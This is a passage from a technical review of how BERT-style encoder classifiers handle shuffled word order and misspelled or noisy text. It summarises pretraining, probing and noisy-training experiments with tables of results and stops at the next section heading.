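where E is the average over sentences and scrambles, p(s) is the probability of the sentence and p(s | t) is its probability once we know the scramble. These probabilities are unknown, so Chen and colleagues estimated them with T5, a text-generating model. One copy of T5 supplied p(s). They trained another on 600,000 scrambles of Wikipedia sentences to restore the original order, and used its probability q(s | t) in place of p(s | t). On average this gives a lower bound on the true value. For a single sentence, the estimate is

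log₂ q(s | t) / p(s) = −log₂ p(s) − (−log₂ q(s | t))

The first term is the surprise of the whole sentence, in bits. The second is the surprise that remains when we know its words but not their order. A sentence with a probability of one in a million has about 20 bits of surprise. If its words allow only one sensible order, q is close to 1 and the scramble provides nearly all 20 bits. If two orders are equally likely, q is ½ and the scramble provides 19 bits, without the one bit that may determine whether the cat or the mouse is in danger.

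In a test on 2,000 artificial sentences, the reordering model restored the word order in 94.8% of cases when the words allowed only one sensible reading, as in "Sam throws the rock". For sentences such as "Sam beats John", it succeeded in 50.6% of cases, close to the 50% expected when two orders are equally plausible.

Chen and colleagues then scrambled examples from seven tasks that RoBERTa had labelled correctly, and tested whether the information score predicts whether RoBERTa keeps its label. Their statistical model included sentence length and gave each task its own baseline and slope. The overall slope was positive, at 1.87, so predictions were more stable when the order was easier to recover. The interval runs from −0.09 to 3.67 and just includes zero, although they call the effect significant. The score is also an imperfect measure of redundancy, because rare words make a sentence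 more surprising and can raise the first term whether or not the order matters, and the statistical model corrects only for length.

The differences between tasks are more informative than the average. On SST-2, RoBERTa almost always predicted the same label after reordering, even when the original order was hard to recover. On RTE, it kept its label when the order was easy to recover, but its consistency was close to random when the order was hard to recover.

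Redundancy can therefore explain much of the stability on RTE. On SST-2, the flat curve suggests instead that the classifier doesn't need to recover the order at all, because the label usually depends on words such as "thrilling". Keeping the label is reasonable in both cases if the classifier must choose one of the normal classes. The high confidence is harder to defend, particularly since people in Gupta and colleagues' experiment could rarely label the destroyed examples. But many of those examples also had missing or replaced words, so the experiment doesn't show how often people can recover the meaning when the words are only shuffled.

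The argument does not apply to PAWS. Its swapped sentences are fluent, and a journey from New York to Florida is as plausible as one from Florida to New York, so only the word order distinguishes them. BERT had access to that order but still labeled nearly all the pairs as duplicates until its training data included enough such pairs labeled as non-duplicates.

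## Retraining experiments on word order: what the encoder learns and what fine-tuning uses

The pretrained encoder may be under-sensitive in the reordering tests because it doesn't represent word order. Alternatively, it may represent order, but fine-tuning on tasks that can be solved from a few keywords doesn't teach the classifier to use it. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers have pretrained new encoders on shuffled text and searched the vectors of existing ones for information about order.

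### Why order enters only through positions

Suppose a network like BERT had no position vectors. Shuffling the tokens would then only reorder the rows of the matrix H, which we can write as multiplying H by a permutation matrix P. Q, K and V become PQ, PK and PV, and the attention formula gives

softmax(PQ(PK)ᵀ / √d) PV = P softmax(QKᵀ / √d) PᵀPV = P softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The first step holds because softmax works on each row separately, so reordering the scores before or after it gives the same result. The second holds because PᵀP is the identity matrix. Each token therefore gets the same vector as before, in a new place. The feed-forward network processes each token separately, so the result holds for all twelve layers. The vector C of the classification marker doesn't change, so the classifier gives every reordering of the same tokens the same class and confidence.

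*On the Interplay between Positional Encodings, Morphological Complexity, and Word Order Flexibility* (2025) cites a theoretical comparison, which also found that BERT without position information is essentially a bag of words.

### Absolute positions in BERT, relative positions in DeBERTa

BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa learn one vector for each position in the input. If eᵢ is the vector of the token at position i and pᵢ is the position's vector, the first layer's score for tokens i and j is roughly

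(eᵢ + pᵢ) W (eⱼ + pⱼ)ᵀ = eᵢWeⱼᵀ + eᵢWpⱼᵀ + pᵢWeⱼᵀ + pᵢWpⱼᵀ

where W combines the weight matrices for Q and K. (The formula leaves out some rescaling and the vector that marks the first or second text.) The four terms compare content with content, content with position, position with content, and position with position. They all share the matrix W, and later layers receive content and position mixed together in one vector.

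DeBERTa keeps the two apart. Its score, before scaling, is

Aᵢⱼ = Qᶜᵢ · Kᶜⱼ + Qᶜᵢ · Kʳ_δ(i,j) + Kᶜⱼ · Qʳ_δ(j,i)

The vectors marked c come from the tokens' content, and those marked r come from a table of relative positions. The index δ(i,j) = i − j + 512 gives the tokens' distance and order, capping distances beyond 512. He et al. dropped the fourth term because it adds little when positions are relative. They divide the score by √(3d) instead of √d because it now has three terms. Every layer uses the same table, so each gets position information directly.

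When a typo adds extra pieces to a word, BERT gives the later tokens new position vectors. DeBERTa uses the distances between tokens, and those between the later tokens stay the same.

Relative distances aren't always enough to fill in a masked word. In "a new store opened beside the new mall", both "store" and "mall" follow "new". He and colleagues therefore add absolute positions after the last layer, just before the model predicts masked words. A classifier that discards this part after pretraining gets word order from distances alone. It can still distinguish any two orders, because each token's distance from the marker at the front gives its position.

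In a small-scale pretraining experiment, removing either of DeBERTa's position terms lowered accuracy on MNLI from 86.3% to about 86%, and on RACE, a set of school reading-comprehension questions, from 71.7% to between 69% and 70%. These tests used normally ordered text, and a model can improve on such text while still giving a scrambled sentence the same label as the original. There appears to be no published test of how DeBERTa classifiers respond to shuffled or swapped words, and the design alone isn't enough to predict it. BERT also has access to word order, but it did not use word order on PAWS until it was trained on labels that depended on it.

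### Pretraining on shuffled sentences

Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, pretrained networks with RoBERTa's design on 16 GB of books and Wikipedia. For one network, they shuffled each sentence so that no word stayed in its place. For others, they kept blocks of two, three or four words together. They compared these with a normally pretrained network and three baselines:

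- a network pretrained on words drawn at random from the whole collection, in proportion to their frequency, so that words no longer appeared with their usual companions
- a network pretrained on ordered text without position vectors
- a network with random weights and no pretraining

They then fine-tuned all the networks on normally ordered examples. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Pretraining | QQP | SST-2 | MNLI | RTE | PAWS |
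|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 91.3 | 93.8 | 86.1 | 73.6 | 94.5 |
| Four-word blocks shuffled | 91.4 | 92.5 | 83.8 | 70.9 | 94.3 |
| Single words shuffled | 91.0 | 90.4 | 82.6 | 68.5 | 89.7 |
| Words drawn from the whole collection | 85.6 | 83.2 | 71.9 | 53.7 | 58.6 |
| Ordered text, no position vectors | 87.8 | 83.2 | 63.4 | 54.8 | 57.2 |
| None | 81.5 | 82.0 | 65.7 | 53.0 | 56.6 |

Pretraining on sentences with shuffled words lowered the average score over seven tasks by only 3.3 points. Depending on the task, it still provided 72% to 98% of the gain that normal pretraining gave over no pretraining. Mixing words across the whole corpus lowered the average score by about 18 points. Sinha and colleagues conclude that masked-word pretraining helps mostly because the network learns which words occur together, and much less because it learns grammar. Their results on CoLA, the task most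 likely to contradict this conclusion, varied too much between runs to be useful.

Fine-tuning can teach even a network pretrained on shuffled words to use word order. On PAWS, where a classifier that ignores order scores about 56%, one such network reached 89.7%. It must have learned from the labelled sentence pairs which differences in order matter.

The network without position vectors did worse on MNLI than the one with no pretraining. The permutation formula suggests a reason. Without positions, all masked tokens in a text have the same input vector and therefore the same output vector, so the network has to make the same prediction for all of them. Its low scores reflect poor pretraining as well as the lack of word order, so they overstate how much these tasks depend on order.

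Sinha and colleagues had used the same random seed for every sentence, so sentences of equal length all had the same new order, and the network might have learned to undo the shuffling. When they repeated the experiment with varied seeds, most scores barely changed, and accuracy on PAWS rose to 92.0%.

### Clues to order in the shuffled text

Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) examined the same networks in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* and found that the shuffled text still contained several clues to word order.

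The most important clue to word order left in shuffled text comes from tokenisation. Sinha and colleagues shuffled the words before the tokeniser split them, so the pieces of each split word stayed together in order. The network could learn from these pieces that neighbouring positions belong together. Ravishankar and colleagues trained small networks on text shuffled before or after splitting, and found that the position vectors reflected distance more clearly when the text was shuffled before splitting.

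A random shuffle can also leave some neighbouring words together. In a sentence of n words, a given pair of neighbours stays adjacent and in order with probability (n − 1)! / n! = 1/n, which is 20% for five words and 4% for 25.

Sentence length is a weaker clue, because some words are typical of short sentences, such as "thank" in "thank you". Ravishankar and colleagues tested this with artificial text in which the words within each sentence were in random order. The position vectors showed no pattern when all words came from the same distribution, but a pattern appeared when short and long sentences used different words.

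They then checked whether the full-sized networks' final vectors still contained information about position. A simple classifier was given the vectors of two words from an ordered sentence and trained to predict which word came first. With 10,000 training examples, it was right 80% of the time for the normal network, 72% for the one pretrained on shuffled words and 50% for the one without position vectors. Position information therefore survives the twelve layers, but this doesn't show that the shuffled network had learned which orders are normal in English, because the test sentences themselves supplied the order.

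Another experiment explains why these traces are useful. Ravishankar and colleagues took the network pretrained without position vectors and added them just before fine-tuning. Scores didn't improve on four of five tasks, and on MNLI random noise had a similar effect. Fine-tuning can apparently teach a network which orders matter only if pretraining, even on shuffled text, has already taught it to work with positions.

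In *Vocabulary Shapes Cross-Lingual Variation of Word-Order Learnability in Language Models*, Mayer Martins, Jumelet and colleagues (2026) compared shuffling subword tokens with shuffling whole words in ten European languages. They trained small text generators from scratch on parliamentary speeches and measured surprisal, the average of −log p(next token). Shuffling subword tokens raised surprisal more, and the difference was largest in languages such as Finnish and Czech, which tend to have more subword tokens per word. Shuffling after tokenisation breaks up words as well as sentences, so some of the damage is not caused by the change in word order.

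Mayer Martins and colleagues reordered the words in all sentences of the same length in the same way, much as Sinha and colleagues first did. An irregular order was still harder for the generators to learn, so they couldn't simply undo it. Reversing whole sentences made little difference. But these models process text from left to right, so the effects may be larger or smaller in BERT.

### Tasks that need more word order

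Ravishankar and colleagues also fine-tuned the networks on tasks harder than those in GLUE. The table gives F1 scores for CB, ReCoRD and MultiRC, and accuracy for the other tasks, all as percentages.

| Task | Normal | Single words shuffled | No position vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCoRD (reading comprehension) | 73.5 | 61.1 | 23.8 |
| WSC (pronouns) | 73.5 | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| CB (entailment) | 88.2 | 79.7 | 63.5 |
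| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 62.9 | 55.7 | 52.7 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 77.6 | 72.4 | 66.0 |
| WiC (word senses) | 67.4 | 63.0 | 55.4 |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 61.6 | 59.7 | 55.6 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 67.8 | 66.2 | 52.8 |

Pretraining on shuffled words lowered scores by an average of 8.1 points on the first six tasks and 1.75 on the last two. One of the pronoun examples is "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him." A reader can't tell who "he" is without knowing who did the explaining, and only the order of the names shows that. On WSC, the network pretrained on shuffled words did no better than the one without position vectors, so fine-tuning did not make up for the missing word order there, although it did on PAWS.

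The large losses on ReCoRD and WinoGrande may arise because both datasets were filtered to remove examples that a model could solve from superficial cues. But word order itself may not account for all of the loss. Shuffling also separates the parts of names and fixed phrases, so a model pretrained on shuffled text may learn less about what they refer to.

The two teams agree on most of the evidence. A classifier needs to learn little about word order in pretraining to handle sentiment, duplicate questions and ordinary entailment. It needs to learn more for tasks that depend on who did what to whom, and labelled examples don't always teach this.

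### Evidence that the encoder represents order

A normally pretrained network learns word order, even though GLUE scores hardly show it. Sinha and colleagues masked the verb in sentences where another noun separated it from its subject, then checked whether the network gave the correct singular or plural form a higher probability than the incorrect one. The normal network was right 91% of the time and the one pretrained on shuffled words 59%, where guessing would give 50%. The two networks were only 3.4 points apart on MNLI.

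According to *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026), Ettinger found in 2020 that scrambling a sentence worsens masked-word predictions before any fine-tuning.

Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, looked for word-order information in the vectors of uncased BERT. For each layer, they trained a small classifier to tell from a noun's vector whether the noun was the subject or the object of its verb. In "the chef chopped the onion", the roles are clear from the words alone. For nouns in such typical roles, the classifiers did well from the first layer on.

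For nouns in unusual roles, the early layers mostly indicated the wrong role, and the right one appeared only around the middle of the network. Since typical sentences are far more common, an average over all sentences would have hidden this change.

Papadimitriou and colleagues then swapped the nouns to produce sentences like "The onion chopped the chef". Both versions contain the same words, so any difference in the vector for "onion" must come from word order. In the higher layers, the classifiers usually labeled "onion" as the object in the original and the subject after the swap.

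BERT's vectors reflect the exact arrangement of words as well as their rough position. To check whether BERT was using a cruder rule, such as treating an early noun as the subject, the researchers scrambled sentences so that no word moved more than two places. Early words stayed early, but classifiers trained and tested on these sentences were close to chance on nouns in atypical roles.

Experiments on multilingual BERT seem to suggest the opposite. *Shaking Syntactic Trees on the Sesame Street* (Taktasheva, Mikhailov and Artemova, 2021) used attention weights to reconstruct which words in a sentence depend on which. Moving phrases or clauses, or replacing the position vectors with zeros or random numbers, hardly affected the result, but shuffling all the words did affect it.

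The first finding may not be a failure. Moving a clause to the front, as in "That she has been resurrected he manages to tell her", leaves most words depending on the same words as before, so the reconstruction should stay the same. The second finding is harder to explain away, and suggests that many attention links depend more on which words are present than on their positions. But attention weights are only one part of the network, and the experiments on subjects and objects found information about word order in the vectors that the network passes on.

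### Whether fine-tuning uses it

Sinha and colleagues fine-tuned and tested their normally pretrained network on both ordered and shuffled text. Their results let us estimate how much of the drop in score on shuffled text comes from missing information and how much from unfamiliarity. The fourth column gives the network's score on shuffled text after fine-tuning on shuffled text. The gap between that score and the score on ordered text estimates the drop caused by missing information.

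| Task | Ordered test | Shuffled test | Shuffled test after shuffled fine-tuning | Points lost to unfamiliarity | Points lost to missing order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS | 94.5 | 62.2 | 65.2 | 3 | 29 |
| RTE | 73.6 | 56.7 | 59.1 | 2 | 15 |
| MRPC | 89.1 | 75.9 | 79.2 | 3 | 10 |
| SST-2 | 93.8 | 80.8 | 86.1 | 5 | 8 |
| MNLI | 86.1 | 68.1 | 80.0 | 12 | 6 |
| QNLI | 92.5 | 81.1 | 87.5 | 6 | 5 |

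On MNLI, two thirds of the loss from scrambling comes from the classifier's unfamiliarity with scrambled text. A classifier may therefore change its answer on scrambled text even if it wasn't using word order to understand the sentence. On PAWS, almost all of the loss comes from the missing word order, as expected for a dataset whose labels depend on it.

Correct word order can also help a classifier fine-tuned only on shuffled text. After fine-tuning on shuffled MNLI examples, the normally pretrained network scored 80.0% on shuffled text and 83.0% on ordered text. SST-2 showed a similar gain. The network pretrained on shuffled words gained almost nothing from ordered text on either task. The normal encoder probably produces better word vectors when the words are in the same kind of order as in its pretraining text, and the output layer benefits from them.

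Pretrained knowledge of word order also matters more when labels are few. Sinha and colleagues measured how quickly the networks learned as the training set grew from 64 to 10,000 examples. The network pretrained on normal word order learned most efficiently on every task, with large advantages on RTE, CoLA and PAWS.

Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) tested the two explanations directly in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*. They used HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which the second sentence contains only words from the first. BERT fine-tuned on MNLI tends to label all such pairs as entailment, including "the doctor saw the lawyer" and "the lawyer saw the doctor". MNLI contains almost no pairs with this kind of overlap that aren't entailments.

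If BERT's encoder represents word order, a few examples of one sentence construction should be enough to make the classifier use order in others. Otherwise, BERT would have to learn each construction separately, from many examples. Min and colleagues swapped the subject and object in sentences from MNLI and added as many as 1,215 of the resulting pairs to the training data.

Accuracy on non-entailment HANS pairs that share their words rose from 28% to 73%, while accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%. Accuracy on pairs with relative clauses rose from 33% to 83%, although the added examples contained only swaps. Adding randomly shuffled sentences with random labels didn't help.

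As on PAWS, part of this gain could have come from BERT reversing its old rule, and its accuracy on true entailments did fall. But the best model was about as accurate on true entailments as on the other pairs, which a reversed rule couldn't achieve. The improvement on constructions outside the added data is therefore good evidence that BERT's encoder already represented much of the relevant word order, and that ordinary fine-tuning examples had rarely required the classifier to use it.

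Passive sentences are an exception. After training on the swaps, BERT was right on only 13% of the passive pairs that are not entailments, and with passive examples added instead, it was right on 1%. Min and colleagues suggest that pretraining may not have given BERT a good enough representation of passives for it to learn from a small number of examples. This fits BERT's trouble with passives in the coreference test by Otmakhova and colleagues.

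## Experiments that change the training data

Developers mostly train encoder classifiers on clean text, but people type noisy text into them. If this mismatch causes the failures, training on noisy text should remove them even when the tokeniser stays the same.

### Distribution shift

Let P(x) be the probability of text x in the training data, Q(x) its probability in use, and y(x) its correct class. Distribution shift means that Q differs from P while y stays the same. A review containing "inspird" is an example, because it is much rarer in the training data than in what people type, but its correct class is the same as with "inspire". The classifier's error rate in use is

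R(f) = Σ Q(x) · 1[f(x) ≠ y(x)]

where the last factor is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Training lowers the same kind of sum with P in place of Q. A text with P(x) = 0 adds nothing to that sum, so a classifier can be perfect on the training distribution and wrong on every misspelled text. Swapped sentence pairs such as those in PAWS also fit the definition, but scrambled sentences often don't, because they may have no correct class.

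Clean test text comes from P itself. Naturally noisy text comes from people who make mistakes without meaning to. If q(x′ | x) is the probability that someone who means x types x′, then

Q(x′) = Σ P(x) q(x′ | x), summed over all intended texts x

A spammer or other adversary has no such fixed distribution, because they look for a version that the current classifier gets wrong. Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026), in *Small Data, Big Noise*, express training against an adversary as

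min over θ of E[ max L(x′, y; θ) ], with the maximum over all x′ in S(x)

where θ stands for the network's weights, L for the loss and S(x) for the allowed versions of x. Training on natural noise replaces the maximum with an average weighted by q. A misspelling that one person in 10,000 would type barely affects the average, but it determines the maximum if it has the highest loss.

Natural text also contains few of the misspellings that a program can produce. Le and colleagues took over 3,000 offensive words, generated every misspelling that three attack programs allow, and searched for those misspellings in 34 million comments on news sites. They found 7.1% of the misspellings from the program that imitates typing errors, but less than 0.3% of those from the other two, which they describe as relying on accents and look-alike letters. Training a classifier on all 34 million comments would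 therefore still not expose it to most of the spellings an adversary could use.

### How clean the pretraining text is

BERT was pretrained on English Wikipedia and a collection of mostly self-published books. RoBERTa added web pages that Reddit users had linked to, story-like pages from a general web crawl, and news articles, which make up nearly half of its 160 GB. The first DeBERTa used RoBERTa's sources without the news, and DeBERTaV3 used about the same text as RoBERTa. The web pages are less uniform than an encyclopaedia, but they are mostly articles rather than the comments and messages that many classifiers handle.

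All of this text contains errors. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues inspected 320,000 Wikipedia pages and collected 9,370 English typos from the pages' revision histories. This shows that typos get into Wikipedia and that editors remove many of them. The count includes only corrections that met the researchers' criteria, so it is not an error rate.

*Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts* (Náplava, Popel and colleagues, 2021) measured error rates in texts that people had corrected by hand. In Czech, 5.8% of tokens had an error in pupils' essays and 15.6% in web discussions. In English essays, the rate was 4.7% for native speakers and 6.6% to 11.7% for learners. The English collections contain no web discussions, so the Czech figures are the best guide to the difference between careful and casual writing. These rates count every kind of correction, including punctuation,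 capitals, grammar and missing accents, so the rate of misspelled words is lower.

RoBERTa handles typos hardly any better than BERT, even though it was pretrained on less clean text. It was slightly less accurate than BERT on misspelled adjectives, and the Charmer search changed nearly all of both models' predictions. This comparison doesn't rule out a benefit from less clean pretraining text, because RoBERTa's larger vocabulary and sensitivity to capitals may have cancelled it out.

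Pretrained models can differ because of the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes, as well as the text or tokeniser. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, pretrained text generators of the same design on the same data, using either Muon or Adam. The generators trained with Muon were more robust to corrupted text.

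### What clean labels teach about "inspird"

Fine-tuning reduces the average loss over the labelled examples. If "inspird" appears in none of them, the loss is the same whether the network treats it like "inspire" or like "dull". Any tendency to treat "inspird" like "inspire" has to come from pretraining or, by luck, from what the network learned about other words during fine-tuning.

During fine-tuning, each review containing "inspire" changes that token's vector. The vectors of "ins", "##pi" and "##rd", the pieces of the misspelling "inspird", change only when other words contain them, and then in whatever direction suits the labels of those reviews. Fine-tuning can therefore move the two spellings further apart.

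Adding a misspelled copy of a review to the training data includes its loss in the average that training minimizes. This trains the network to classify the copy correctly, but not necessarily to recognize the misspelled word. If the rest of the review is full of praise, the network can classify it correctly from the other words.

### Pretraining on scrambled words

Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, pretrained three small BERTs from scratch on English Wikipedia. They used normal text for the first. For the second, they kept the first and last letter of each word and sorted the letters between them alphabetically, so "embedding" became "ebddeimng". For the third, they sorted all the letters in each word. They left words of fewer than four letters unchanged. Each model had its own WordPiece vocabulary of 30,522 entries, built from its training text.

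The table gives their GLUE scores on a scale of 0 to 100. The networks trained for 500,000 steps, except in the third row.

| Pretraining text | SST-2 | MNLI | QQP | CoLA | Average of eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 84.7 | 77.1 | 85.2 | 19.5 | 71.2 |
| Inner letters sorted | 78.5 | 70.7 | 82.4 | 10.6 | 67.5 |
| Inner letters sorted, 2 million steps | 84.2 | 77.0 | 85.5 | 13.8 | 70.9 |
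| All letters sorted | 85.8 | 75.4 | 84.4 | 7.2 | 69.4 |

Sorting the inner letters lowered scores by 3.7 points on average, and longer training recovered nearly all of that loss. The network trained on normal text didn't get the extra training, so we can't conclude from the third row that the two kinds of text are equally useful. Sorting all the letters destroys more information than sorting only the inner ones but gave a better average after 500,000 steps, which suggests that differences of about two points are unreliable.

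Sorting a word's inner letters loses little information because few words become identical. "Form" and "from" both become "form", but Sperduti and Moreo found that this happened to only 1,372 of the 1.1 million distinct words in a large collection of British English. The intended word is usually clear from context. When they hid such a word in a normal sentence, standard BERT scored the right candidate highest 96.6% of the time.

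Unlike typos, the scrambling gives each word the same new spelling every time. "People" always becomes "pelope", and the second network's vocabulary has a single entry for "pelope", which the network can learn like any other word. Correct spelling is therefore unnecessary if the same tokens appear often enough in pretraining. The experiment doesn't measure tolerance of typos, because Sperduti and Moreo changed the tokeniser along with the text and did not test the normal network on scrambled words.

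### Fine-tuning on noisy text with the same tokeniser

Eger and Benz changed only RoBERTa's labelled training examples, not its tokeniser. They trained it on texts with light, medium and heavy noise, then compared it with a RoBERTa trained on clean text. They tested entailment, toxic comment detection and part-of-speech tagging, in which the model labels each word as a noun, verb and so on. The table gives the average gain on noisy test text, as a percentage of the score on clean text.

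| Noise in the training text | Tagging | Entailment | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| the same kind as in the test | 16 | 20 | 12 |
| every kind except the one in the test | 4 | 10 | 9 |
| one other kind | 1 | 3 | 7 |

RoBERTa does much better on these tokens after training on them, so the tokeniser's fragmentation is not enough on its own to cause the failures. Mady and colleagues' two DeBERTaV3 detectors are even stronger evidence of this for invisible characters, because they differed only in whether their training text had been cleaned.

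Training on noisy text helps more with some kinds of noise than others. At the highest noise level, natural misspellings lowered the tagging score by about 40% of its clean value, and training on such misspellings recovered 17 of those percentage points. Removing vowels lowered the score by at most 50 points, and training recovered 41. A word without its vowels always has the same spelling, so RoBERTa can learn it almost like a new word, much as Sperduti and Moreo's networks learned "pelope". A word has many natural misspellings, each with its own tokens, and the training text may contain only a few of them.

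Fragmentation isn't a necessary cause either. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, tested an older translation network that builds each word's vector from its characters, without subword tokens. They either put a keyboard typo in every word or replaced words with misspellings and other errors people had made, if their list had one for that word. The table gives the network's German-to-English BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100.

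| Training text | Clean test | Keyboard typos | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 34.8 | 6.4 | 14.0 |
| Keyboard typos | 32.9 | 33.3 | 13.9 |
| Natural errors | 25.8 | 4.8 | 34.6 |
| Mixture of both and scrambled letters | 31.3 | 29.8 | 31.6 |

When the translation network was trained on clean text, typos ruined its translations, even though no tokeniser had split the words into fragments. When the same network was trained on text with typos, it translated misspelled text almost as well as the clean-trained version translated clean text. The training text therefore explains nearly all of the failure in this case. The results for natural errors are less convincing because the training and test errors came from the same list, so the network could have memorised them.

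The choice between subword and character input still matters when the training text contains misspellings. *CharacterBERT* (2020) compared medical versions of BERT and of a variant that builds word vectors from characters, testing both on entailment between clinical sentences. On clean text, their scores were less than one point apart. When 40% of the test words were misspelled, the character-based model led by about five points. Adding misspellings to the training text made both more robust, but the character-based model stayed ahead. Misspellings may be harder to learn from subwords because similar spellings can be split into entirely different tokens, and the network then has to learn each spelling more or less separately.

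### From one kind of noise to another

The benefit of noisy training can be narrow. In the translation table, training on keyboard typos did not help with natural errors, and vice versa. Of about 40 natural German errors that Belinkov and Bisk examined, 34% were phonetic misspellings and 32% were missing letters, and their artificial noise included neither kind.

*Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) confirms that the choice of artificial errors matters. Training on a suitable amount of artificial noise helped with natural errors, with little loss on clean text. Inserted and deleted letters were essential to this result.

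Eger and Benz found that the benefit of training RoBERTa on one kind of noise partly transferred to other kinds. In the tagging task with heavy natural misspellings, training on keyboard typos gained 4 points, while training on natural misspellings gained 17. Training on noise that removes or replaces letters usually helped with other noise of that type. Training on phonetic spellings, or on words with all their letters shuffled, made RoBERTa slightly worse at natural misspellings. The second row of their results suggests that training on a mixture is safer when the kind of noise is unknown. Tao and colleagues found a similar pattern in their sentence-embedding experiment, where training on character noise helped only with character noise, while a mixture also kept the model robust to whole-word changes.

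In *Beyond Clean Text*, Sijan, Rifat and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on speech transcripts helps encoders handle typos. The encoders had to find the words that report an event, such as a disaster, in Bangla news sentences and assign each to one of 40 types. The researchers trained them on 4,504 newspaper sentences (including those set aside for validation), then trained new copies on those plus 3,705 sentences from automatic transcripts of television news. The table gives the large models' F1 scores, averaged over the event types. The typos column averages tests with 10% to 40% of the words misspelled.

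| Model | Training text | Clean | Transcripts | Typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BanglaBERT | newspapers | 68.9 | 58.3 | 50.3 |
| BanglaBERT | newspapers and transcripts | 68.8 | 69.4 | 52.4 |
| XLM-R | newspapers | 70.6 | 56.9 | 61.4 |
| XLM-R | newspapers and transcripts | 71.2 | 69.3 | 62.3 |

Adding transcripts to the training data eliminated BanglaBERT's loss on transcripts but recovered only 2 of the nearly 19 points it lost to typos. Sijan and colleagues report that BanglaBERT's average loss across the two kinds of noise fell from 14.6 to 7.9 points, which hides this difference. More training data alone can't explain the gain on transcripts, since scores on clean text barely changed. But transcripts also differ from newspapers in vocabulary and style, so part of the gain may come from the model adapting to spoken language rather than to recognition errors.

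### Training against chosen typos

Noisy training is less successful when a search picks the typos. In *MockingBERT*, Jezabek and Singh (2022) fine-tuned BERT on IMDB film reviews, with or without added misspellings. They also built a network, MockingBERT, to replace BERT's tokeniser and table of token vectors. It reads text character by character, identifies where each token ends, and produces a vector for it. They trained it on 64,000 sentences from books to reproduce the vectors that BERT's own table gives for the correctly spelled text, even when the input contained errors. They then fed its output into a BERT fine-tuned on clean reviews.

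Their search misspelled up to ten words per review, starting with the words most typical of the review's class, and tried up to four changes in each word. The table gives accuracy in per cent on 500 reviews. A space error splits a word or joins two words.

| Input to BERT | Errors in the training text | Clean | Chosen typos | Chosen typos and space errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tokeniser | none | 88.0 | 60.6 | 58.6 |
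| Standard tokeniser | typos and space errors | 88.4 | 53.6 | 55.4 |
| MockingBERT | none | 86.4 | 56.4 | 53.6 |
| MockingBERT | typos only | 87.2 | 74.4 | 60.2 |
| MockingBERT | typos and space errors | 86.8 | 70.6 | 69.0 |

Training on noisy text and using character-based input helped only in combination. With 500 reviews and one training run per row, the drop from 60.6% to 53.6% for BERT with its standard tokeniser may be partly chance, but a large benefit from noisy text would have been visible. In the last two rows, training on typos alone gave little protection once the search could add or delete spaces.

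Training on a misspelled review teaches BERT little about any one misspelling, because the label applies to the whole review. MockingBERT's training provides the correct vector for each misspelled word, which directly teaches the model that "inspird" means "inspire". This difference may also explain why noisy training worked better in tagging, where every misspelled word has its own label.

Cohen and colleagues put worst-case typos into the training of DeBERTaV3, with only 1,000 examples. The task was to name the relation between two words, for instance that one is a category that includes the other. They used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the pretrained weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. For each example x, they computed the gradient g of the loss with respect to the token vectors E(x) and chose the single-character change z with the largest value of

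⟨g, E(z) − E(x)⟩

This estimates how much each change raises the loss, without a separate test of every misspelling.

Training with the chosen typos barely changed accuracy on clean words, which was 89.6% compared with 89.8% after normal training. It raised accuracy from 60.7% to 65.1% on words with deleted letters and from 56.8% to 62.8% on words with swapped letters, recovering 15% and 18% of the accuracy lost to these typos. Two other methods, which add small random or worst-case numbers to the token vectors, raised accuracy by less than one point. This fits how typos work, since a typo replaces a token's vector with distant ones instead of shifting it slightly.

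A thousand examples can contain only a tiny share of the possible misspellings, and two isolated words provide no context for working out a damaged one. The small gain therefore doesn't show how much training on a large noisy data set could help. It is also unclear whether the method would help with ordinary fine-tuning. On questions from bank customers, training with worst-case changes to the token vectors raised accuracy by an average of 19.6 points with LoRA but only 0.9 points when all the weights were trainable.

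*Towards Robust and Generalizable Training* (2023) reports a similarly partial improvement for BERT in slot filling, the task of picking out details such as a date or a city from a request. Training with noise reduced the harm from typos, but the model was still far from robust, and the training did not help with noise that affects the whole sentence.

### The cost in clean accuracy

In most of these experiments, training on noisy text did little harm to performance on clean text. BERT gained 0.4 points on IMDB, BanglaBERT lost 0.1 and DeBERTaV3 lost 0.2. In Eger and Benz's tests, RoBERTa got slightly worse at tagging and entailment but better at classifying toxic comments, perhaps because such comments already contain many odd spellings. MockingBERT did more harm on short texts, lowering BERT's clean accuracy on SST-2 from 91.4% to 86.2%. The largest loss was nine BLEU points, in the translation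 network trained only on natural errors. Mixing in other noise reduced that loss to 3.5 points.

Whether noisy training is worth the lower accuracy on clean text depends on how many errors the classifier's input will contain. Náplava and colleagues compared clean and noisy training for grammatical analysis, name recognition and translation. Clean training worked better on text with very few errors, but noisy training became better at some error rate below 5%. In grammatical analysis, models did best when the training text had about as many errors as the test text. These results suggest that noisy training would help little with carefully written essays and much more with web discussions.

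Another test used sentences with errors made by users of a translation website, along with corrected versions of the same sentences. A network trained on clean text had a BLEU score of 50.9 on the corrected Czech sentences and 43.3 on the originals. Adding artificial errors to the training data, with frequencies estimated from real corrections, raised the score on the originals to 47.0, recovering about half of the loss, and lowered the score on the corrected sentences to 50.5.

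## Experiments that clean or replace the input representation

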